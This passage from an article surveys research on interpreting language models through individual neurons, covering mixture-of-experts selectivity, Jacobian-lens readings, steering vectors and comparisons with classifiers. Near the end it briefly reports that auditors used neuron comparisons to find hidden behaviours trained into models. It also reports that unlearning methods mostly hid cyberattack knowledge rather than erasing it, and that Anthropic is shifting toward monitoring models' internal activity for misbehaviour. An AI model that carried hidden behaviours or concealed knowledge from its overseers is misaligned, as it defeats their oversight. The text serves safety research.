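| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so a full account of one prediction must cover more neurons in a larger model. Goodfire's experiment also left a shared expert, which is always active, untouched. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

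The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron there will seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post includes no such check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be smaller there.

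### What a neuron writes

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme, both dated 23 November, start from a neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, although its inputs mix computer security with the Bible. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

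They read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later value changes when each earlier value changes slightly. Anthropic explains that the J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, which gives one fixed translation from a layer's activity into concepts. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average.

Shone and Dunlap used it to test three reasons for abandoning neurons. The first was that neurons mix unrelated things, but a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second was that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. The third was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires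 changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds on one occasion. A gated neuron can add w in one context and −w in another, and it still passes even if the two have unrelated meanings.

A direction may also lack a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together. Because these vectors were trained to have these effects, they show what a model can do with a direction, but ordinary neurons may never behave this way. Still, such effects could arise in neurons, because each neuron's output is a fixed vector at varying strength, added to the outputs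 of many other neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained classifiers and steering methods. They selected neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. In *AxBench*, SAE features chosen by their labels had steered models much less well than trained methods, though the two studies used different tests.

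Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to find what finetuning had changed. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also examined models after "unlearning" meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

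### Tuning curves with an output side

Part of this work is tuning analysis again, since descriptions of neurons still often start from the passages that activate them most strongly. Arora and colleagues identify what activates their "say a capital" neuron, the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, but they also locate the neuron in a circuit and measure its effect on the answer. Georgopoulos had only the first kind of information about a motor cell. Fetz had wanted to trace each unit's contribution through its connections, as this work does.

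Artificial neurons may also suit this approach better than biological ones. Each artificial neuron applies the same known function to its two sums, and its output vector is the same for every input, whereas chemicals such as dopamine can alter a biological neuron's responses from one moment to the next. Researchers can also set any artificial neuron to an exact value.

The theoretical defence of tuning curves by Dorrell and colleagues does not apply directly to language models with gated neurons, because it relies on firing rates that can't be negative, and gated neurons produce both positive and negative values. The best argument for analysing language models by neuron is empirical. Circuits are about a hundred times smaller when researchers describe them using MLP neurons instead of the entries of the MLP's output, and some neurons recur in models with different designs and training data.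 Neither finding shows that a neuron is the right unit for every computation. The line-length count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a curve that no single feature contains, and someone who described it neuron by neuron would also have to piece the curve back together.

Another concern is that explanations based on single neurons may be incomplete, which was part of Dey, Taylor and colleagues' (2025) objection to them in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. testingthewaters (2026) adds, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on the prompts researchers study. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, where a neuron that looks simple in ordinary text may do something else. It is also unknown how far the results apply to the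 leading laboratories' own models, whose architectures are not public.

Anthropic's interpretability team is putting less effort into decomposing models into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. This was its main aim for years, and it is the project that clean neurons would help most. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports a substantial shift over the past year towards work that could help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour and investigating its causes.
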